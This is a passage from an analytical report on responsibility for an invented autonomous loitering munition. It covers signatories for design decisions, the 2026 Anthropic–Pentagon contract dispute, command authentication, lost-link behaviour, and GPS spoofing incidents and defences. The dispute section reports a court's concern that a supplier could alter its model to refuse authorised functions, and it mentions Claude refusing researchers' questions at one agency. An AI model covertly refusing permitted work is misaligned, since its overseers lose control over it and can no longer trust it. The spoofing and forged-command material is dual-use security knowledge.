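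Whether one of these decisions is acceptable also depends on the others. A loose threshold may be tolerable if an attentive operator checks each dive, and continuing without contact may be tolerable with a strict threshold over empty country. But a weapon that has a loose threshold and continues without contact for two hours over a populated area is unsupervised and wrong about half the time, even though each engineer could have made a defensible choice about his own part.

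### What a chain of command would need at this stage

A design-stage chain would first need a named official for each decision. One workable allocation for the munition, given below, assigns the decisions about force to officers and the factual questions to people who can measure the answers.

| Decision | Who would sign | What the record would state |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Senior officer of the sponsoring service | Why the munition must work without a radio link; the highest acceptable rate of wrong selections |
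| Target profile | Targeting officer, with a lawyer's written advice | The measurable features, and the civilian objects that share them |
| Training data | The ministry's chief engineer, on the contractor's certificate | Where the data came from and what they lack |
| Threshold | Senior officer of the sponsoring service | Both error rates, the settings rejected and the mix of objects assumed |
| Area and time | Officer representing the units that will use the munition | The smallest and largest settings, and the defaults |
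| Interface | Officer responsible for operator trials | How many munitions one person can supervise, and how often operators caught errors |
| Lost contact | Senior officer of the sponsoring service | The default, and whether a commander can change it |

A signature means little if the official cannot refuse to give it. An official who thinks the loose setting is too dangerous must be able to stop the programme at that point, and a superior who disagrees should have to overrule the refusal in writing and sign for the decision instead. Programme managers are poor candidates to sign for decisions about force, because their careers often depend on delivering on time and within budget.

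The official also needs to understand the question. An officer who sees a 2% false alarm rate and does not ask how many other objects the munition will examine could approve the loose setting in good faith. The official needs advice from an engineer who does not work for the contractor, and figures that describe consequences. "About half of all strikes will hit something other than a radar vehicle" would be more useful than a graph of detection rates.

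The written record should let a stranger reconstruct the decision years later. For the threshold, it would give the options, the test results behind them, the reasons for the choice, the name of the person who made it and the conditions under which the approval lapses. If the engineers retrain the software, both error rates may change, and the official would have to decide again. Legal review and the ministry's approval to field the weapon are separate steps, but these records would make both easier.

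Finally, somebody has to give this knowledge to the commander who will use the munition, preferably on a single page, since a captain may have only ten minutes to plan a launch. The page might state that the approved setting assumes at least 20 radar vehicles per 1,000 objects, that the training set contained no television vans, and that the munition continues its attack after losing contact. The captain would sign for the page and would then be responsible for keeping within those assumptions. Reports from the field should go back to the officials who signed for the design decisions, because they can reveal problems those officials did not know about, such as repeated strikes on weather radars.

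### Engineers outside the chain, and too many people in it

One objection is that most of the people who do this work are civilians. A colonel can give orders to a captain, who may face a court martial for disobeying them, but not to an engineer at a private firm, who can resign.

The chain of command does not need that power, because it can treat the contractor as a source of certified facts. The firm would sign that it measured a false alarm rate of 2% on a described set of objects, and that it has disclosed the gaps in the training data and any restriction built into the software. A state official would sign for accepting a weapon with those properties. If the firm's certificate is false, the ministry can use the contract and the courts against the firm. The weak point is that the official depends on the firm's candour about matters that only its engineers fully understand. Independent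 tests reduce this dependence but do not remove it.

More signatures could also mean less responsibility. SIPRI raises the concern that distributing control over many people may further dilute moral responsibility for the use of force, and Article 36 feared something similar from the broad procedures that Australia and Britain proposed. In the invented programme, whoever wrote the requirement could blame the engineer for the threshold, the engineer could cite the requirement, and both could blame the operator for failing to cancel.

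Assigning one person to each decision answers part of this objection, since the file would show who chose the loose setting and what they knew. To cover harm from a combination of choices, one senior official would also have to sign a statement that the seven decisions are acceptable together, and would answer for the whole even if each decision had its own signatory. Officials might still come to sign as a matter of routine, and whether signing by name makes people choose more carefully is an empirical question. Investigators would need the same information, which is another reason to keep the record.

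Article 36 made the more basic criticism that principle (b)'s reference to responsibility over a weapon's life cycle "adds little" unless states also explain how autonomy can strain the link between a commander's responsibility and accountability. The same criticism applies to earlier and later appeals of this kind. A text from PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, calls for human control over lethal weapons at all stages of their life cycle. Verdict, a trade publication, summarises a recommendation that states consider human control in research, development and acquisition. Neither the PACE text nor this recommendation would help an engineer choose between two thresholds.

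A list of decisions with a signatory for each supplies much of the missing detail, but it cannot so easily answer a point in Article 36's commentary. Discussing the principle on human-machine interaction, Article 36 noted that "operational context" could mean the circumstances of a particular use or something as broad as use at sea. Officials at the design stage know the context only in the broad sense. They can approve a munition for sparsely populated country, but they cannot know that a fair will open in the valley on the day of the launch. Their signatures can therefore add to the commander's judgement about a specific attack but cannot replace it. Israel's argument that people exercise judgement through design is sound only if the handover gives the commander enough information to judge what officials could not know at the design stage.

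Article 36 also warned that armed forces may gradually change their expectations about responsibility as they adopt new technology. A written record could make this worse if each programme copied its predecessor's acceptable error rate, but the record would at least let someone compare the rates over ten years and see how they had changed.

### A supplier's limits and a state's authority

The contractor's place in the chain of command became a public dispute in early 2026, when the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. They disagreed over contract terms for a general-purpose model, not over a particular weapon, but the dispute raised the question of what a supplier may do when it believes its product is unfit for selecting targets.

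According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

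Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the limit on weapons mainly as a judgement about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he held that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the necessary oversight and guardrails did not yet exist. He said the company had offered to work with the department on improving reliability and that the department had not accepted.

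Hegseth treated the restrictions as a question of authority. According to the court, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later he wrote publicly that the company wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

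The department's best argument was that Anthropic had claimed an "approval role in the operational decision chain", as Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum of 2 March. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. If that is accurate, a person outside the chain of command could have delayed or blocked an order during an operation, and the department had good reason to refuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage policies. Those policies were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

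Under the arrangement proposed for the munition, Anthropic's assessment would have gone into the design record as a supplier's certificate stating that its tests did not support using Claude to select targets. A state official could still have decided to use Claude for this, but would have had to sign for setting the warning aside. Neither Amodei in his statement nor Hegseth in his post identified an official with that duty. An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's contractual power to prevent the use, but does not specify who in the department must judge whether the model works well enough.

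The courts considered instead whether the government could lawfully exclude Anthropic. On 27 August the district court ruled largely for the company. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that designating it a supply chain risk violated the procurement statute the government had relied on, but accepted that the defence department could choose any AI supplier it liked. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under a separate statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary.

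*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains how the two results can coexist. The appeals court read the statute before it as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk, a reading the dissenting judge rejected. The court did not dispute that the statute in the California case required a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The district court had given less weight to an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff used the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to resolve the problem.

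For weapons, the appeals court's concern with restrictions inside the model is the more important one. A ministry can read a contractual limit before it signs, but if a supplier trains a model to refuse certain tasks and does not fully disclose this, a commander may discover the limit during an attack. This is a strong reason to require disclosure in the design record. But the ruling also shows that a refusal could end a firm's defence business, and an engineer who knows this has a reason to leave an objection out of the certificate. The official who signs would then be judging the weapon without the information he or she most needed.

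Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

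## Authenticating orders and keeping the ability to stop the weapon

A contract can stop a supplier from interfering with a commander's orders, but it can't stop an enemy from doing so by radio. The army that ordered the loitering munition against radar vehicles needs a technical way to ensure that the munition accepts orders only from its own crew, and that it behaves acceptably when no order can get through. These two needs can conflict, because a munition that checks its orders too strictly may reject a genuine order to abort.

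### How a munition can check an order

The captain's order to abort an attack is a short string of bits, which anyone who knows the format can transmit. Authentication adds a number, called a tag, that only the captain's side can produce. Before launch, technicians load the same secret number, called a key, into the munition and the crew's control station. The station calculates the tag from the order and the key, then transmits the order and tag together. The munition repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and obeys only if the tags match. An enemy who changes "abort" to "attack" would need a new tag and cannot calculate one without the key.

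Encryption hides the content of a message, but it does not by itself prove who sent the message or that nobody altered it on the way. A requirement for "an encrypted link" may therefore leave out authentication.

An enemy could also record a genuine order with its valid tag and retransmit it the next day. To prevent this, designers put a counter in each message, and the munition rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. A recording could still work if jamming kept the original order from reaching the munition, because its number would still be unused. A time stamp prevents this by letting the munition reject any order more than, say, ten seconds old, but it requires a clock that the enemy cannot shift. Many receivers take their time from navigation satellites, whose signals an enemy can imitate, so it is prudent to use both a counter and a time stamp.

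An enemy without the key can still try to guess the tag. A tag of t bits has 2^t possible values, so each guess succeeds with probability 2^-t. For 32 bits, the chance is about one in 4.3 billion. At 1,000 attempts a second, random guessing takes about 50 days on average to succeed, or half that if the enemy works through the tags for one order without repeating any. The munition flies for only two hours, so the enemy can make 7.2 million attempts, with about a one in 600 chance of success. But if the enemy tries this against 100 munitions, there is about a 15% chance that at least one will accept a false order. With a 128-bit tag, guessing at the same rate would take about 10^28 years on average, and the longer tag adds only 12 bytes to each message.

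A designer who kept the short tag could program the munition to ignore its radio after receiving a few wrong tags. The enemy could then deliberately send wrong tags to block the captain's abort order.

In public-key authentication, the control station signs orders with a private key, and the munition checks them with a related public key that cannot produce signatures. An enemy who takes apart a captured munition therefore finds nothing that would help to forge an order. However, a common type of signature adds 512 bits to each order, and longer messages are harder to get through a jammed channel.

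The army can also require different keys for different orders. If one key authorizes every order, an intruder who steals it from the least protected truck can forge any of them. A forged abort order wastes a munition and perhaps leaves a radar working, whereas a forged order to change the target can send the munition into a village. Many officers should therefore be able to abort, but arming the warhead or changing the target could require two keys, one held by the captain and one at brigade headquarters.

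Authentication confirms that the sender has the key, but not that the sender is the captain or that the order is lawful. An intruder who takes over the captain's control station can send orders with valid tags.

Forged orders are already used in the war in Ukraine. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" says his unit poses as the operators of Russian drones and sends the drones false commands. For a time, one command made drones disconnect from their controllers, fail to reconnect and fall. Secret did not describe what checks the drones made, but they evidently accepted the forged orders. In January 2026 Yaroslav Filimonov, head of the Ukrainian electronic warfare company Kvertus, wrote in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones* that Russia was adding protection against injected commands.

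### Storing, distributing and revoking keys

An enemy who cannot guess a 128-bit tag will try to steal the key, and some munitions land intact on enemy territory, where the key could be extracted. If the army loads the same key into a batch of 300, a single dud could expose the other 299. If each munition has its own key, a stolen key compromises only the munition it came from. A chip that erases its memory when someone opens it also makes the key harder to extract.

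Individual keys are harder to distribute. If any of 40 control stations might have to take over any of the 300 munitions, each station needs all 300 keys, and an enemy who captures one station obtains them all. If the army instead loaded each station with only the keys for its own launches that day, a neighbouring crew could not abort a munition after an artillery strike killed the crew that launched it.

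Revoking a key means instructing weapons to stop accepting it. A munition in a depot can receive that instruction by cable, but one already flying in a jammed area cannot receive it. Designers can make keys expire automatically, but if the abort key expires during a flight, the crew can no longer stop the munition. It would be safer for the keys that authorize arming and retargeting to expire quickly and for the abort key to stay valid until the flight ends.

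Much of this is administration, but the weapon's design limits what an army can settle after buying it. If a munition has room for only one key, or must return to the factory to have it changed, no procedure in the field can provide separate authorities or quick revocation.

The army does not need to keep the authentication method secret, since a sound method remains secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the keys. States could therefore share more information about this part of a weapon than about its targeting software. For example, a government could publish its rules on who may hold an abort key without helping anyone forge an order. In a 2020 working paper, which appears in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Brazil proposed that governments share their practices on chains of command and control and on cyber-security against hacking and spoofing.

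### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are a historical case of command authority built into hardware. According to US Air Force doctrine, these coded locks prevent anyone from arming or firing a nuclear weapon until someone enters an authorised code. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy them for all nuclear weapons that the United States had dispersed or would disperse to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

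A memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- guarding against a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
- making sure that a group or foreign power that seized a weapon could not use it

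Wiesner thought the last aim could not be fully achieved without further work on a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Unlike principle (f), his list gave designers a description of the people the safeguard had to stop.

The lock did not determine who was in command. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the number, and that readiness would not change if the American custodial officer with the weapon held it. Wiesner called the rest a "communication and management problem", whose difficulty depended on which level held the number and whether different weapons had different numbers.

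The well-known story that the unlock code at American missile silos was once 00000000 is poor evidence about the locks Kennedy ordered, although any lock would fail if everybody knew its code. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, cautioned that the story confuses permissive action links with other systems for controlling use.

The programme also showed that such a safeguard is hard to add late. Some bombs could not easily take the electro-mechanical lock, so Wiesner proposed mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. He had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a missile that was particularly difficult because it was small and might be deployed far forward. He recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons so that the option would always exist. A cheap loitering munition is also small and used near the front, so adding a safeguard late is similarly difficult.

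A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon inert if no code arrives, but a lock on arming does not help a crew's captain stop a loitering munition that has already been armed and launched. That is when the munition is most dangerous, and if radio contact is lost, the attack may go ahead.

### Unprotected video in Iraq

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 off-the-shelf software to intercept live video from American Predator drones (extract in Small Wars Journal, *Insurgents hack U.S. drones*, 2009). The drones had sent the video over an unencrypted link. A senior defence official said there was no evidence that the militants had jammed the signals or taken control of the aircraft (Lawrence Journal-World, *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*). Authenticating the pilot's orders would not have hidden the video, which could show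 militants what the Americans were watching.

The US government had known about the weakness since the 1990s but had assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it, according to The Daily Beast (2009). Fixing it later was cumbersome because adding encryption to the decade-old system meant upgrading several components of the link between the drones and ground control, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). The design record for a new weapon should therefore state what kind of enemy the designers assumed and when someone must recheck that assumption. For example, engineers choosing a radio may correctly assume that only a major power could read its signal, but other adversaries may gain that ability while the weapon is still in service.

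### What the munition does when it loses contact

Jamming can block an order even if it is authenticated. The designers of the loitering munition therefore have to choose what it does when it loses contact, and each of the four usual responses gives the enemy a different advantage.

| Response | If the enemy jams the link | What a successful forged abort order would add | If the captain urgently needs to stop the attack |
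|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The attack goes ahead without supervision | It would stop an attack that jamming could not | The attack goes ahead |
| Loiter | The attack waits, and fails if the fuel runs out | It would end the attack at once | The captain can try to regain contact until the fuel runs out |
| Return | The attack fails, and an armed munition flies towards its own side | Very little | The attack stops, but friendly troops may be in danger |
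| Self-deactivate | The attack fails | Nothing | The attack stops, but falling wreckage or explosives may hurt someone |

If the munition deactivates itself whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it by jamming and doesn't need to forge an abort order. If it continues after losing contact, the enemy can stop it by radio only with a forged order, so the army depends heavily on authentication. A munition that checks authentication tags properly will reject the forged order under all four settings.

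Secret's unit has learned to exploit drones that turn back when jammed. He told Laichter and Moroziuk that some jammed drones fly on, while others return to the last place where they had a stable signal. His unit jams a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it advances again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. Designers could prevent the cycle by requiring a new authenticated order before a munition that has turned back resumes its attack, although the enemy would still have prevented the first attempt.

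The hardest case for a commander is an emergency in which an abort order can't get through. Suppose two buses stop beside the weapon's target, a radar vehicle, and the captain's screen freezes before the order is transmitted. Continuing the attack is then the worst response, but if the weapon always deactivated in such cases, any jammer could defeat it. The sponsor needs some way to compare the harm from continuing with the harm from deactivating.

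Designers could make the invented munition switch to its strict setting when it loses contact with its operators, though it would then miss a few more radar vehicles. On the loose setting, the software made 19 correct selections and about 20 wrong ones. If operators cancel 80% of the wrong selections and none of the correct ones, about one strike in six hits the wrong object. Without contact, about one in two does. On the strict setting, losing contact raises the share of wrong strikes from about one in 80 to one in 17.

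The response can also depend on the stage of the attack. Before an operator confirms a target, the munition could circle for ten minutes, then fly to an empty area and disable itself. After confirmation, it could complete the last few seconds of its dive.

Even with a good link, an abort order has a deadline. A munition that starts its dive 600 metres away and travels at 60 metres a second hits after ten seconds. Suppose the display takes one second to update, the operator takes four to react, the order takes one to arrive and the munition needs two to turn away. That leaves two seconds to spare. If interference forces the station to repeat the order for three seconds, the order arrives too late for the munition to turn away. Testers can measure each interval, so the requirement can set a maximum for the whole sequence.

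A timer that ends the mission without a radio order should be separate from the targeting software, since a fault in that software may be why the mission needs to end. Deactivation must also leave the explosive safe for anyone who finds the munition.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised Directive 3000.09, requires testing and training to provide confidence that a weapon will complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Jamming blocks that input, so a jammed weapon that cannot keep within its limits must end the engagement, but this provision does not make loss of contact itself a reason to stop. The 2012 version had a specific rule that, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms were not to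 select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the revised directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure. An American designer would therefore struggle to claim that a lost link was unforeseeable. These provisions may have changed since then. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg report.

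### How jamming leads designers to add autonomy

A designer who wants a weapon to keep working under jamming can give it more of the operator's tasks. Many Ukrainian drones, for example, now have a "target lock", according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator finds a target on the screen and marks it, and software then follows it and steers the drone during the final seconds. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* summarises his interview with Business Insider, in which he called this useful because operators frequently lose the signal to Russian jamming shortly before impact.

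Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, likewise reported in June that people still flew the drones manually to the target, and that neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the flight. A weapon that only follows an object chosen by a person is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition. But engineers now make some decisions the pilot used to make, such as how closely an object must resemble the marked vehicle after smoke has hidden it, and whether the drone breaks off if it loses sight of the target. The pilot may no longer be able to cancel the attack when a civilian car pulls alongside.

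An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a drone that an operator guides to the right area and that searches for and identifies the target itself if contact fails. If such a drone also attacks without further approval, it is an autonomous weapon. The expert considered complete autonomy seriously limited because an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Another expert, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman, said that the software does not "understand" the situation the way an operator does.

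It is unclear how widely Ukraine uses the more autonomous designs. Zhluktenko said that all the systems now in the field keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. But an expert in UNN's article saw AI in target selection and recognition in practically every Ukrainian demonstration of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. The two accounts may partly describe different weapons. Filimonov wrote in Novyny.LIVE that no mass-produced drones that could find and strike targets without an operator had appeared in 2025, although tests were under way.

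In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, people chose the bases and routes in advance, when they had time to study them. Drones that lost their signal continued along programmed routes and automatically hit assigned targets, according to 24 Kanal's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь, украинские дроны вышли на новый*. Choosing targets in advance is easier to justify for aircraft parked at a known base than for vehicles moving through a town. Russia is also making its drones less dependent on outside signals. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported that they can navigate with stored pictures of the terrain.

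A radio that resisted jamming would remove only one of the reasons for autonomy. Nikita Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that autonomy also lets one operator control more drones, as 24 Kanal reported. American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 states that the pace of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

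Jamming can cut the invented munition off from its operator, so the enemy can decide whether the munition is supervised. The official who approves it should therefore judge the target profile and the threshold as if nobody will be watching, even if the manual promises an operator for every launch.

### Keeping the operator connected by cable

Ukraine also uses fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's orders. An enemy therefore has no radio link to jam or to use for sending a false abort order. The pilot can keep watching until impact and abort the strike if a civilian appears. According to Vivdych (2026), these drones make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

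In his article for Novyny.LIVE, Filimonov argued that fibre-optic drones had not replaced radio-controlled ones in 2025 because they cost more, carry the extra weight of a spool, can snag, and manoeuvre poorly in dense urban areas. His company sells electronic warfare equipment, so he has a commercial interest in radio control remaining in use. The later figure from the National Guard suggests that at least one large force now accepts these drawbacks for most of its drones.

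Cable would not suit every weapon. At 100 kilometres an hour, the loitering munition would unwind 200 kilometres of fibre in two hours, much of it in circles. A cable can also break, so even a fibre-optic drone needs an instruction for what to do if it loses contact. But the National Guard's experience weakens the claim that jamming forces designers to choose autonomy. A sponsor who asks for a weapon that selects its own targets under jamming should have to explain why a cable, a shorter range or a more resistant radio would not meet the need.

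## Protecting position and time against false signals

A cable or a resistant radio keeps the captain in contact with the loitering munition but does not ensure the munition attacks in the right place. When the captain limits an attack to one valley, the munition enforces the limit by comparing its calculated position with a stored boundary. Like many drones, it calculates that position mainly from satellite signals, which an enemy can imitate.

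### How a receiver calculates position and time

A navigation satellite broadcasts where it is and the exact time at which its signal left. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

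The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error. It therefore needs four satellites, as Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) notes, and it calculates position and time together. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 metres, which is how far light travels in that time.

The American GPS, Europe's Galileo and Russia's GLONASS all work in this way. Their signals are weak on arrival, and Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares them to a couple of light bulbs more than 20,000 kilometres away. The format of the open civilian signals is public, and an ordinary receiver does not check who sent them. A nearby transmitter can therefore send signals that produce a consistent but wrong answer. If all the signals arrive late by the same amount, the receiver treats the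 delay as an error in its own clock, so it calculates the wrong time but the correct position. If the delays differ from one satellite to another, the calculated position changes.

Suppose the captain's valley is five kilometres wide, and false signals shift the munition's calculated position three kilometres east of its true one. The munition then searches a strip three kilometres too far west, with three fifths of it outside the valley. Its log would show no breach, because it records only calculated positions. The attack could fall on a town that the captain had excluded.

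A false time could extend the two-hour limit on the flight, or make the munition reject a genuine abort order as out of date. False time is easier to guard against than false position. A quartz clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by about seven milliseconds in two hours. That error would ruin a distance measurement, but it is far smaller than a mission limit can tolerate. Designers can run the limit from an onboard clock that the crew sets before launch, and never let satellite time change it.

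### A test in New Mexico and a capture in Iran

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test on 19 June 2012 in which a University of Texas team used false signals to move a flying drone. The Department of Homeland Security had invited the team to White Sands Missile Range for the test. The drone was unmodified, about a metre and a half long and weighed about 4.5 kilograms. It hovered on autopilot about 18 metres above the ground. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team transmitted signals that made the drone's calculated position drift, and the autopilot compensated by flying in the opposite direction. In the last three demonstrations the false signals indicated a climb, and the drone descended sharply.

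This drone also carried inertial sensors, a magnetometer and an altimeter. Its software ignored the GPS height and used the altimeter's. But it still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its height, and the false speed was enough to force the drone down. A designer who adds a second sensor therefore has to trace every way satellite data can affect the result.

The evidence comes from the team itself and concerns one civilian drone model using civilian signals. Control was brief, and a safety pilot stood by. The University of Texas at Austin's announcement, *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, called the test the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was technically feasible. The test did not establish how often a takeover would succeed against a military weapon. Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash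 but hard to steer it precisely, because the person sending the false signals has to know its true position to within metres at every moment. Precise steering matters less against the munition, however, since an error of a few kilometres in any direction could take it out of the valley.

Iran had claimed a much greater success six months earlier. In December 2011 it captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American surveillance drone, with only minor damage, about 225 kilometres inside its border with Afghanistan. The Iranian government said that its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it. According to an Iranian engineer, Iran jammed the link to the operators, which made the autopilot head for its home base by GPS, and then supplied false coordinates so that the drone landed in Iran.

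Shepard and colleagues considered the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. The university's announcement also treated them as unproven. Some experts speculated that Iran could have jammed the military signals and imitated the civilian ones, if the Americans had programmed the drone to fall back on civilian GPS. Whatever happened in 2011, a designer should not include that fallback without a further check, because it lets an enemy with a jammer force the weapon to use civilian signals.

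### Interference with aircraft and ships

False signals are now common near wars. IATA (2026), the international airline association, reported that spoofing incidents in 2025 were 193% above their 2023 level and jamming incidents 67% above it. The exact growth is uncertain, because a year earlier IATA's director general said that spoofing had risen by 500% between 2023 and 2024 (Nigerian NewsDirect, 2025). If both figures measure the same thing, every 100 spoofing incidents in 2023 became 600 in 2024 and 293 in 2025, which means that either spoofing fell by about half in a year or the reporting changed.

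Latvia's state air navigation company recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). The 379 cases from January to April 2026 were 5% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

The worst interference at sea has accompanied the war between the United States and Iran. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships on threats in the region, counted more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours in March 2026. Reports in August were below the March peak, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British body that collects incident reports from shipping. In September, JMIC (2026) still described recurring interference in the Arabian Gulf, and a UKMTO overview in October listed 18,049 anomalous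 ship positions in a week, according to Gulf News' *Strait of Hormuz crisis*.

These numbers come from civilian equipment and count different things, so nobody can convert them into a failure rate for weapons. They do show that a munition is likely to meet false signals that nobody aimed at it. Analysts who spoke to The Insider for *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* thought the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, as well as Iran, might be among the sources of the interference. On 9 November 2026, about 140 airliners over the North Sea had GPS interference for about 20 minutes. The company that analysed the data could neither confirm nor rule out a passing Russian convoy as the source, according to Ta Nea's *Ρωσικό πολεμικό πλοίο ύποπτο για παρεμβολές GPS σε 140 επιβατικές πτήσεις* (2026). A designer who plans only for deliberate attacks on the weapon would underestimate how often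 its calculated position will be wrong.

All the airliners landed safely, and Dutch controllers guided seven of them towards Amsterdam. Ships' crews can take bearings on the coast, as UKMTO (2025) advised them to do. Even so, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and people in the industry widely blamed GPS interference, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* (2025). The head of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Yachting Monthly of speculation that Iran had sometimes used spoofing to make crews believe they were still outside Iranian waters. If so, those crews crossed a boundary without knowing it, as the munition does when it leaves its valley. A munition without an operator has no controller or lookout and can use only the checks its designers installed.

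### What each defence catches and misses

**Authenticated civilian signals.** Since 24 July 2025, Galileo has offered Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. Its satellites send a digital signature with their navigation data, which a suitable receiver can use to confirm that the data come from Galileo and that nobody has altered them (European Commission, 2025). This exposes a transmitter that invents or changes the data. But the receiver calculates distances from the signals' arrival times, which the signature does not cover. If someone rebroadcasts a genuine signal with a delay, the signature remains valid but the distance is wrong. Galileo's operators plan a further service to authenticate the ranging signal itself, and were still qualifying its critical elements when the European GNSS Service Centre published *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*.

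The interval between checks also matters. In 2012, the proposals for authenticating civilian GPS left five minutes between checks of each signal, according to Shepard and colleagues. A munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than eight kilometres in that time. Receiving several satellite systems without authenticating them doesn't help much either. In October 2025, ships reported interference with equipment that used GPS, Galileo and GLONASS together, according to JMIC (2025).

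**Encrypted military signals.** M-code is an American military GPS signal that an enemy cannot generate without the keys, and it resists jamming better than older signals do. An enemy could still jam it at close range, and encryption alone does not stop an enemy from rebroadcasting it with a delay. The US Air Force launched the first satellite able to transmit M-code in 2005. *GPS Modernization* (2024), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, found that delays to ground equipment and receivers were still preventing widespread use 19 years later. A sponsor who requires M-code should therefore also state what the munition will use if the receivers arrive late.

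**Directional antennas.** An antenna with several elements can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a hostile transmitter. It can also reveal when signals that should come from satellites across the sky are all coming from one place. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026) reports advice that shipowners follow progress on such antennas. They work less well against several transmitters in different directions, or one high overhead. Extra elements also add size and cost, which are easier to accommodate on a ship than on a small munition.

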